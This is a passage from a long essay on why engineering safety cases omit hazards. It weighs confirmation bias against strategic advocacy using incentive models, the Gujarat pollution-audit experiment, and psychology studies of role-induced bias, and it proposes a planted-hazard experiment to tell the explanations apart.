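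Suppose the reviewer of a safety case gains 1 from approving a safe system and loses 9 from approving an unsafe one. The reviewer breaks even when the probability of safety is 90%, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If the author may apply only once and the reviewer must then decide, the author stops the research and applies as soon as the probability reaches 90%, because more research could only put the approval at risk. If the results are bad enough, the author gives up, because further research costs more than the remaining chance of approval is worth.

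Suppose there are 180 systems, half of them safe, and research takes negligible time and money. Each system's author keeps researching until the probability that the system is safe reaches either 90% or zero. All 90 safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones reach 90%. The reviewer approves these 100, gaining 90 from the safe systems and losing 10 × 9 = 90 on the unsafe ones. The net gain is zero, the same as if the reviewer had rejected every application unread. If the research had continued until it was clear whether each system was safe, the reviewer would have gained 90.

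The author in this example has disclosed everything and holds the same beliefs as the reviewer. But when research takes so few resources, an impartial investigator would have continued it and exposed the ten unsafe systems. The safety cases for those systems are therefore one-sided by the definition used here. A reviewer with more to lose would demand a higher probability of safety and approve fewer unsafe systems, but each would do more damage, and the net gain would still be zero.

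The reviewer does better when it can demand more research. Henry and Ottaviani compare the single application with two stronger regimes, one in which the reviewer can keep demanding research and one in which it commits to a standard in advance. They link these regimes to the history of American drug regulation, in which Congress strengthened the regulator after a toxic medicine killed 106 people in the 1930s and again after the thalidomide disaster. When research costs nothing and delay does no harm, either stronger regime leads to full information and no mistakes.

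Research on real systems is expensive, though, so a tougher standard has a drawback. The author gives up sooner when early results are poor, and more good products never reach approval. A reviewer who can commit to a standard in advance will therefore choose a somewhat more lenient one than a reviewer who keeps asking for more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, society does best when the company decides when to apply. But their measure of society's gain includes the company's profit from approval, so someone who cares mainly about keeping unsafe systems out of service will give this result less weight.

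One of their footnotes connects the model to the ten tests. The outcome would be the same if only the company saw the results and could choose which to disclose, provided the reviewer could see how long the research had lasted. Otherwise, the reviewer couldn't tell what was missing.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Models like these show how a self-interested author would behave. The best evidence that people in a similar position behave this way comes from environmental audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take readings.

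The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Teams from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the places where these auditors had taken readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

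Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants under the old system. For particulates in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

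The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. Incompetence can't easily explain this difference, because the same firms did both kinds of audit.

The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, mainly for plants that exceeded the limits many times over.

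The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but there was no comparison group with the other reforms and no bonus.

### From auditors to authors

Under the old system in Gujarat, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. They conclude that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the numbers. This may be partly because the audit report had a fixed format with a space for every pollutant, so auditors couldn't please a plant by simply leaving out a bad reading. Someone writing a safety case can usually leave out unfavorable evidence, and so has less need to lie.

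The auditors' position is closest to that of a consultant who writes a safety case for a fee, or an independent assessor whom the developer chooses and pays. A company that writes its own safety case is more like the plant being audited. Nobody can assign it a system at random, because the main reason to ask the company is that it knows its own system. Duflo and colleagues mention a closer parallel, the environmental impact assessments that Indian developers must submit for new projects. A former environment minister complained that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

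The auditors were also unusually easy to check, because a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can check a claim of one fatal accident in a million years that way, though a second team could repeat some of the tests or search for hazards from scratch.

Before the experiment began, Gujarat's regulator, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. So the experiment can't be used to estimate how many safety case authors leave out bad news, but it does show that changing who pays and who checks can greatly change what the same professionals report, as the advocacy explanation requires.

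### Accidents, liability and conscience

The obvious objection is that an operator suffers from its own accidents, whereas a pollution auditor doesn't have to live with the pollution. An explosion can destroy the plant, kill the operator's staff and bankrupt the company. Henry and Ottaviani acknowledge that liability or a damaged reputation could make approval of a bad product worth less to the company, but they leave this out of their main model.

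Suppose approval is worth £100 million to a company, and an unsafe system has a 20% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company £300 million. The expected loss is £60 million, so a company that cared only about money would want approval even if it knew the system was unsafe.

If the accident would cost £600 million, the expected loss rises to £120 million and the company no longer wants approval for a system that it knows is unsafe. But it usually doesn't know, and if it thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is unsafe, the expected loss is £96 million and it still profits from approval. No regulator would accept those odds. Liability brings the company's interests closer to the regulator's, but they match only if the company bears the full cost of an accident, including the harm to passengers and neighbours. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and the manager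 who needs approval this year may have left long before anything goes wrong.

The law can also punish concealment directly, whether or not there is an accident. This should deter lying more than omission, because an author who left something out can claim to have thought it unimportant. It also deters only if someone is likely to find out. Gujarat's rules already allowed the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors and void their other reports, but auditors still made up readings. Punishing concealment may also discourage a company from looking for hazards at all, if its lawyers fear that a record of a known hazard will count against it in court.

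Many authors are conscientious, as White was about the train door, and most engineers would presumably be ashamed to hide a failed test. The advocacy explanation can allow for many such people. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the author conceals nothing, yet the research still ends earlier than the reviewer would want. Some authors may also come to believe the case they were hired to make, which is different from choosing what to show.

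Even a conscientious author needs to be hired, and when the company chooses who writes or assesses its safety case, a reputation for leniency may bring in more work than one for candour. Duflo and colleagues describe the old audit market in Gujarat this way. But they also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, so at least a few plants must have thought an honest report worth paying for.

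## When incentives change what authors believe

Authors A and B both listed six of a system's ten hazards. A's search missed the other four, and B left them out to help get approval. Author C also finds all ten, but C's company badly needs the approval, and this affects how C reads the evidence on the same four. One hazard rests on a single odd sensor reading and another on an accident at a rather different plant. C decides that none of the four is credible and reports six. A better search wouldn't have helped, because C had already seen that evidence. But C isn't hiding anything either, and sincerely believes the safety case.

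Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where wanting to reach a conclusion changes what a person sincerely believes. In an influential 1990 account, Ziva Kunda distinguished between accuracy goals, where the reasoner wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where the reasoner wants a particular answer.

If someone offered B and C money for a correct private count of the system's hazards, B would give the correct answer, ten, while C would still say six. A would also say six, but would have made that mistake even with nothing to gain from approval. Several psychologists and economists have used this principle in experiments, paying people for accuracy to find out whether they believe what they have argued.

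### Learning one's side before or after the facts

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer reported one of the best-known experiments in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew that they had the same pages. Each guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral outsider would consider fair.

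The two then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. They bargained with real money, with $1 standing for $10,000. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side paid $25,000 in legal fees. That left the plaintiff with about 56 cents, so both had good reason to settle.

Some pairs learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before they read the file, and the others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses. The pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle. Bluffing can't easily explain this, because both groups had the same money at stake and the same reason to bluff once the bargaining began. They differed in whether they had read the evidence knowing which side they were on.

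*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer people settled when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the old and new results favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success, which seems generous. They found that participants giving more weight to their own side's arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. The replication therefore gives some support to the direction of the original result but casts doubt on its size.

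*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias in what each side considered fair. Researchers asked both sides, among other things, which other districts were comparable with their own. The respondents were real negotiators, but Autor notes that their answers may have been strategic. A union official who names only districts with high salaries may sincerely think they are the right comparison, or may just be bargaining.

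### Advocates with nothing left to gain

Babcock's bargainers still had money to win when they judged the case. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, removed that motive. They gave 149 students a file about an employee whose company accused him of stealing from its safe. Each student acted as an intern for the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading for that side. Then the role ended, and the students could earn €5 by predicting what a real German court had decided on the same evidence.

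Of the students who had written for the prosecution, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of those who had written for the defence. In a second experiment, with 92 participants, a correct prediction earned €100 in one case out of ten. The gap was about the same, with 56% of the prosecution side and 40% of the defence side predicting a conviction. The statistical evidence is not very strong, because both results rely on a test that counts only differences in the expected direction, and the second reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only after Engel and Glöckner excluded seven people whose own verdict differed from the one they predicted.

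The students' ratings of the evidence are more informative. Before they had a role, they rated how convincing they found the same kinds of clue in everyday stories, on a scale from −500 to 500, and they rated the clues again at the end. In the first experiment, the prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence of innocence by 125 points on average, while the defence's interns lowered theirs by only 16. For evidence of guilt, the defence's interns lowered their ratings by 55 points and the prosecution's raised theirs by about 10. Both groups looked up each item about equally often. The students seem to have reached their predictions mainly by discounting evidence that hurt their side, much as C did with the last four hazards.

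Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a larger gap among 391 American law students. The students took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading and then predicted, anonymously, who would win. About half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played the judge. Most of the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the class to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect. He points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

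Spamann prefers the name "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people have left the role and lost any motive to distort their view. Engel and Glöckner make a similar argument. The argument is not conclusive, though, because a wish can influence how someone first reads the evidence, and that reading can outlast the wish. Engel and Glöckner themselves expect an interpretation to stabilise once formed. They also describe research by Dan Simon and colleagues, who found that people assigned to investigate for one side of a university cheating case began to want that side to win.

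These experiments may support the bias explanation as much as they do motivated reasoning. Engel and Glöckner's interns had no real client, and their pay didn't depend on the pleading. They were assigned a conclusion to argue for, much like Leveson's honest engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe.

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, six of them preregistered, with 3,104 participants in total. Offering people an incentive to advocate changed what they believed about character, guilt and punishment. This happened even when they could earn money for holding true beliefs, and even among professional lawyers, who are trained to keep advocacy and belief separate.

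Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the effect is automatic and that people can't control it. That may go too far, since Spamann cites an earlier experiment in which bargainers lost the bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own case. The result is also difficult to apply to safety cases because people were given an incentive to advocate, which makes it hard to tell whether the reward or the arguing changed their beliefs.

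### Experts and auditors with a client

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who have more professional reputation to protect than law students and whose ethical codes require them to be objective whichever side hires them. The researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop in return for doing paid consultation, and 108 of them reviewed case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

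All the experts scored the same four offenders on two standard measures of risk, working from real case records. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as more dangerous. The difference was much larger on the measure that left more to the expert's judgement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

The published accounts mention no bonus for accuracy, so some of the experts may have skewed their scores on purpose to please a client. Murrie doubted this, telling Pacific Standard in *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". He may well be right, but an expert who deliberately skewed scores would be unlikely to admit it.

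Financial auditors are in a similar position, since the company whose accounts they check also pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases, all near the edge of what the accounting rules allow. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

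Eight percentage points is a modest difference, but these auditors had good reason to be careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The direction of the bias is less clear. Every auditor had an imaginary employer, so working for the company may have made some of them lenient, or working for the investor may have made others strict.

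The auditors earned nothing for being accurate, so their answers can't show what they believed. Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether incentives change belief, each with 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight accounting and finance professors had put on the company.

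In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but it was more than $4 million below the professors' valuation. In the second experiment, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

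The first experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and a third group could win further business from the client. How the agents were paid did not significantly affect their private valuations. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to someone with a stake in the outcome affected beliefs more than money did.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that money is what distorts authors' beliefs, because the experiment had just 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and pay, and could have missed anything but a large effect. The results for the flat-fee agents still show that people can come to share a client's view without earning anything extra for it. In the second experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the sellers' agents still gave estimates about $5 million higher than the buyers'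 agents did.

### Knowing what the audience wants

Moore's agents knew which valuation their clients wanted to hear. In 1999, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner reviewed the research on accountability, which is people's expectation that they will have to justify their views to someone. Tetlock argues that it matters a great deal whether people know what that person wants to hear.

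Tetlock and two colleagues tested three predictions in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, and their results supported all three. People who haven't yet taken a position tend to shift towards their audience's view if they know it. If they don't know it, they think more flexibly and try to anticipate objections. People who have already taken a position spend most of their effort justifying it.

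Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. The kind that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", where people expect, before they make up their minds, to answer to someone they respect whose opinion they don't know.

Most of this research was done in laboratories and may not transfer fully to working life. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies evaluated an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to.

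A safety case author usually answers to at least two audiences. The employer wants approval. The author may also know the reviewer's views fairly well, particularly if they remember which arguments the same office accepted before. By the time the reviewer reads the document, the author may have signed a statement that the system is acceptably safe. If Tetlock is right, the author has reason to conform at first, and then has a position to defend. Hard questions at that stage may improve the defence of the top-level claim without making the author doubt it.

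Conforming to the reviewer isn't always harmful. An author who knows that the reviewer distrusts any safety case without failed tests can conform by reporting the failures. Conforming becomes a problem when the author cares more about the employer's opinion than the reviewer's. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

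### From experts to engineers

None of these experiments involved engineers writing safety cases. The auditors and forensic experts come closest, because they too have technical training and professional standards, and one side hires them to give an impartial judgement. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reports that Murrie also compared his results with evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis. So neither professional training nor a technical subject seems to be enough to protect against bias.

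But in nearly all of these experiments, people received evidence that had already been gathered. An engineer decides which tests to run and whom to interview, and may never produce the unfavourable evidence. The experiments help to explain how someone like C could discount a hazard, but they give little reason to think that a reward would make an author overlook one. Engel and Glöckner's finding that search hardly mattered doesn't settle this, because their students had to read all the evidence at least once.

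The size of the effect is even harder to carry over to safety cases. Authors may work on a safety case for years, which could deepen their commitment or give them time to correct their views against the facts. Spamann compared students who learned their side five days ahead with students who learned it just before the argument, and found no clear difference. But that range is narrow, and he didn't assign the timing at random.

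Some engineering evidence also leaves little room for interpretation, such as a relief valve sticking during a test. The difference between Murrie's two measures of risk suggests that the bias will be worst where the evidence leaves most to judgement. Safety cases require many judgements of this kind, including whether a hazard is credible, whether a failed test was a fluke, and whether an older system is similar enough for its record to count.

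Some authors therefore quite likely come to believe a one-sided safety case because they work for the company that needs it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. How common this is among engineers is unknown, and neither the 14 points from a German laboratory nor the 30 from an American law class should be applied to them.

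### Four cases instead of two

The dispute over safety cases has treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether the distortion comes from the wording of the task or from the author's reward, which may be an employer's goodwill as well as money. The second is whether the author sincerely believes the safety case or knows that it is one-sided. Either source can occur with either state of belief, so there are four combinations.

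| Source of the distortion | The author believes the safety case | The author knows it is one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the task | A sets out to show that the system is safe, looks where it has worked before and finds only six hazards | D finds ten hazards but thinks the job is to argue for safety, and lists the six that fit the argument |
| Reward for approval | C finds ten hazards, wants approval and comes to think that four of them aren't credible | B finds ten hazards and lists six to get approval |

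Author D is new. D gains nothing from approval and would answer truthfully if asked about the four omitted hazards. But D was instructed to "demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe", and so argues one side, as a debater would, assuming that someone else will argue the other. D would have listed all ten hazards if the task had been to list every known one.

Rewards can lead people to make sincere mistakes as well as deliberate omissions. People who argue about safety cases tend to overlook this and attribute sincere mistakes only to wording, so they treat some evidence as more decisive than it is. Hobbs reported that nobody at QNX had intended to mislead, but that doesn't rule out rewards as the source, because rewards can change what people sincerely believe. A change in what people report after a change in who pays them also doesn't prove that they were lying before. The Gujarat auditors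 who invented readings must have known what they were doing, but auditors who had sincerely talked themselves into leniency might also have become stricter under the new system.

The boundaries between the four cases aren't sharp. Someone who writes a pleading for the prosecution has both a conclusion to argue for and a side to serve, and Engel and Glöckner's experiment can't separate the two. An author can also move from one case to another. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman point out that people who notice they have acted against their beliefs want to resolve the inconsistency, and that changing the beliefs is easiest because they can't undo the act. B may knowingly leave out four hazards, defend the list to colleagues and reviewers for a year, and end up convinced that the four never mattered. B would then say the system had six hazards, even if offered money for an accurate count.

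## How the two explanations could be told apart

People who work with safety cases don't always separate the two explanations. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts, some of whom thought it dangerous that a manufacturer could overlook or omit things in its own argument. Cheng and colleagues attributed such gaps to "confirmation bias and/or conflicts of interest of the manufacturers". The "and/or" is understandable, since outsiders usually see only the finished document.

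### Why the document isn't enough

Suppose author A misses four hazards and author B hides the same four, so both submit the same list of six. A reviewer who thinks A and B are equally likely to have written the list should still think so after reading it, because either would have produced it. Learning later that four real hazards are missing wouldn't help the reviewer tell A and B apart either.

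Comparing many safety cases might help a little more. The reviewer in this example accepts a total risk of eight in a million, so B needed to omit only two of the ten hazards. An author who omits hazards on purpose and worries about getting caught would presumably stop there. If many authors did this, the total risks they report would cluster just under the limit, while oversights like A's should leave the totals more scattered.

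But honest engineers would produce the same cluster if they kept improving each design until it met the limit and then moved on to other work. Author C, who sincerely dismisses hazards because the company needs approval, might also become less sceptical of them once the total was low enough. A cluster would show that authors care about the limit, which is to be expected.

### Evidence from outside the document

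One test is to compare the project's test log with the safety case. If the log shows ten tests and the safety case mentions five, somebody on the project had the other results, so a poor search can't explain why they are missing. The log doesn't show whether the author thought those results irrelevant, as C would, or hoped that nobody would ask. If the log and the safety case match, the author may have been open, or nobody may have run the tests that could have failed.

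Private notes and emails can show what the author of a safety case was thinking. An email asking a colleague to keep a hazard out of the document until after approval would point strongly to strategic advocacy. A long note to oneself about why a sensor reading must be wrong would look more like cognitive bias. Investigators sometimes obtain such records after an accident, as the official review of the Nimrod crash did. However, safety cases that end in an accident are an unusual sample, and engineers who expect lawyers to read their email will be careful about what they write.

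Paying authors for a correct private count of the hazards would distinguish B from A and C, but nobody knows the correct count for a real system, so a researcher would have to judge the authors' counts against a second team's findings.

Another test would be to compare engineers who need approval for their safety cases with engineers who write them purely for practice. If both groups left out as much, rewards couldn't be the main cause. Engineers who write safety cases only for practice are hard to find in industry. In Embedded's recorded interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Hobbs says that the companies he works for never give engineers on safety-critical systems a bonus for delivering on time, although engineers on other systems do get one. If this was true of QNX during its earlier certifications, its engineers had less reason than most to hurry the product through, yet their safety cases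 still missed more than twenty problems. But QNX itself presumably wanted the certificate to sell the product, and its engineers knew that.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose the author must still show that the system is acceptably safe, but gets the same pay, thanks and prospects whatever the reviewer decides. According to the bias explanation, A still looks where the system has worked before and lists six hazards. According to the advocacy explanation, B no longer has a reason to leave anything out and lists ten. C should also list ten if the reward disappears before C reads the evidence. If it disappears afterwards, C may still list six, because wanting the reward has already shaped C's opinion, and that opinion can persist.

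Now suppose that the author still gains from approval but has to argue that the system is unsafe. A looks for hazards and finds all ten. B still wants approval, so B fills the report with minor doubts that are easy to answer and leaves out the same four hazards as before. C also wants approval and again decides that those four aren't credible.

QNX came close to trying this in 2018, when it was seeking a new certificate and asked its engineers for reasons to doubt that its product was safe. They raised doubts that could hurt its case, including whether the faults QNX deliberately introduces into the core of its operating system during testing resemble the random errors that occur in real use. Hobbs reports that QNX couldn't fully dispel this doubt and took steps to make the tests more realistic. Someone like B would be unlikely to have volunteered it. The episode therefore favours the bias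 explanation over the advocacy explanation, though the evidence is only one company's account of itself. The episode is equally consistent with author D, who argues whichever side the instructions assign.

In the third thought experiment, the author is offered a ticket that pays £1 million if the system has a fatal accident within a year. Each hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, so the ticket is worth about £10 to B, who thinks there are ten hazards, and about £6 to A and C, who think there are six. If all three care only about the expected payout, B should buy the ticket at £8, and A and C should refuse it.

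In practice, nobody would give away a secret for an expected profit of £2. An author who would lose their job after an accident might buy the ticket as insurance, whatever they believed. It is also a bad idea to promise someone who helps to prevent fatal accidents £1 million if one happens. A better bet would be whether an independent team, given a month, will find a credible hazard that isn't on the list. The stakes could then be larger, and everyone would soon know who had won. B and D would bet that the team will find one, and A and C would bet that it won't.

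The bet can't separate A from C, who both believe what they wrote. Reversing the claim can't separate B from C, who both still want approval. Used together, they separate all four authors:

| Author | Does the list grow when the claim is reversed? | Does the author bet that the list is incomplete? |
|---|---|---|
| A (poor search) | Yes | No |
| B (deliberate omission for approval) | No | Yes |
| C (motivated reasoning) | No | No |
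| D (argues the side assigned) | Yes | Yes |

### Ten planted hazards

An experiment with hidden hazards could test rewards and private beliefs as well as the wording of the claim. A researcher builds a simulated system, such as the controls of an industrial press, and plants ten hazards in it. An engineer can find each one by running the right test or opening the right maintenance record, and the computer logs what the engineer looks at.

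One contributor to the mailing-list dispute, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), doubted that anyone could identify confirmation bias without assuming something about how the world really is. Planting the hazards deals with this problem, because the researcher knows what they are and doesn't have to assume anything about them.

The researcher randomly assigns half the engineers to argue that the system is acceptably safe and the other half to argue that it is unsafe. Within each half, some engineers earn a bonus if a reviewer approves the system, and the rest earn money for accuracy. For example, they might gain £20 for every real hazard in their report and lose £20 for every false one. They would then expect to earn the most by listing every hazard that is more likely than not to be real. Without the deduction, they would do best to list every hazard they could think of.

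The researcher then counts how many of the ten hazards each engineer found, privately believed in and reported. To measure private belief, the researcher unexpectedly offers each engineer, after the report is final, a further payment for a correct list of the hazards, which the reviewer will never see.

The table below shows the results we would expect from each explanation if it alone were true, using the same numbers as for authors A, B and C. Each cell gives the hazards found, believed and reported, in that order.

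| Explanation | Argue "safe", paid for approval | Argue "safe", paid for accuracy | Argue "unsafe", paid for approval | Argue "unsafe", paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Advocacy | 10, 10, 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 6 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Motivated reasoning | 10, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10 |

Only the wording of the claim matters in the bias row, and only the payment matters in the other two. Advocacy and motivated reasoning lead to identical reports, so an experiment couldn't distinguish them by counting reported hazards alone.

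Real results would be messier. Suppose that engineers who argued "safe" for an approval bonus found eight of the ten hazards on average, believed seven were real and reported six. They would have missed two hazards, dismissed one they found and concealed another. The two they missed might simply be hard to find. To check, the researcher needs another group that is asked to find out whether the system is safe and is paid for accuracy. If that group also finds eight, neither the wording of the task nor the bonus explains the two missed hazards.

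The researcher should also count false hazards, because people who set out to show that a system is unsafe may report more real hazards simply by reporting more hazards overall. According to Hobbs, the engineers at QNX raised many possible problems and then ruled out most of them. The extra false hazards may also be a burden for a reviewer who has only a week to read the result.

If engineers paid for approval found fewer hazards than engineers given the same instructions but paid for accuracy, either explanation could account for the difference. Wanting approval might have made the first group search less well without noticing, or they might have deliberately avoided the suspicious parts of the system so that they would have nothing to hide. The bet on a second team would help distinguish these, because an engineer who had deliberately avoided something suspicious would expect the team to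 find it.

The number of engineers needed depends on the size of the effect. If it were as large as in the table, a few in each group would be enough. But if reversing the claim changed the average by only one hazard, and the standard deviation within each group were two hazards, the researcher would need about 63 engineers arguing each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold.

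The experiment would still differ from real work. Engineers who take part would probably guess that the researcher had planted something, and they wouldn't have spent three years on the system. A £100 bonus is also a much weaker incentive than a career, so if it made no difference, someone who favoured the advocacy explanation could reasonably argue that it was too small.

People who favour the bias explanation don't agree on when the bias should be worst. Leveson's argument suggests that it is worst when the claim is stated early. Hobbs says in the *Iceberg* interview that authors must put the argument together before they look for evidence, because "otherwise you get confirmation bias". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise links the bias to safety cases that people write after the fact, as a paperwork exercise. Both views could be right, since an early claim may distort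 the search for evidence and a late argument may distort which evidence is selected. But unless people who favour the bias explanation specify which effect they expect, almost any result could count in their favour.

### What researchers have tested

A limited search found no controlled experiment that varied either the top-level claim or the author's reward in a safety case, though it could easily have missed recent work, especially from 2025 and 2026. The closest was Hobbs's 2015 experiment, which varied the notation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) addresses a different question, namely which methods people use to decide whether to trust a safety case and what barriers they face in using them.

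Research on software security has come closer to the planted-hazard design. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review code that contained security vulnerabilities. A randomly chosen group received no special instructions, while the others were told that the researchers were interested in security. They report that telling reviewers this made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code.

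So a few words of instruction can greatly change what experienced people find, which makes the bias explanation more plausible. But the comparison group wasn't trying to show that the code was secure and may not have been thinking about security at all, whereas someone writing a safety case thinks about safety from the start. The experiment also didn't reward anyone for missing a vulnerability, so it provides no evidence about the advocacy explanation.

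During the 2014 mailing-list dispute, Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, suggested several experiments to find out which kinds of error reviewers are good or bad at spotting, whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders them in finding weaknesses, and which types of evidence help to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. He also asked how far one can "prime" a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe, and how this affects the review, which was the question closest to the bias explanation.

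To test priming, a researcher could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed safety case, tell one group that a respected assessor had already approved it, and count the flaws each group found. This would show whether expecting a system to be safe can weaken the search for flaws even when nobody gains from approval. The result might not apply to authors, who might behave differently from reviewers. Leveson believes that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors, but that also needs testing.

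The nearest evidence again comes from software. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli studied whether an earlier reviewer's comment influenced 85 developers reviewing code. A comment about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider made them more likely to find another bug of that type. Comments about more familiar bugs had no such effect, and priming didn't change how often the developers found other types, so its effect can evidently be narrow. But these comments pointed to a problem, and reassurance might work differently.

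The shortage of experiments extends well beyond bias. Habli and colleagues complain that almost nobody has tested the claims people make for safety cases. The main review of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Interviews are particularly unhelpful for telling bias from advocacy, because A and C would sincerely say they had been fair, and B would say so too.

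Mathematical methods for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves have had little testing. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them and found some form of empirical assessment for only two. Proponents usually just worked through an example that gave a plausible answer.

Habli and colleagues think it pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, since a safety case at least costs money that could have paid for other safety work. They would rather researchers proposed rival accounts of how safety cases change what people do and tested which best fits the observations. The bias and advocacy explanations suit this approach because each describes step by step how a hazard disappears from the document.

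Habli and colleagues are less optimistic about running controlled experiments in industry. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share the data behind them, funding is scarce, and senior managers are unlikely to pay for the same work twice. Holding everything else constant might also remove the pressures that matter in practice. They prefer experiments in principle, but expect case studies of real projects to be more feasible. In a case study, researchers could trace how a hazard recorded in the test log is treated in the final document, but they couldn't randomly assign how the document's author is rewarded.

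Rae also suggested that opponents in disputes as entrenched as this one should design the experiment together. Leveson, who was on the other side of the debate, replied that he "makes much sense" and disagreed only about the safety record of railways. A joint design would suit the planted-hazard experiment, because each side could otherwise explain away an unwelcome result. Before anyone saw the data, the two sides would have to agree how large a bonus counts as a real incentive and how many extra hazards reversing the claim should uncover.

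## The defence that reviewers will attack the case, and its critics

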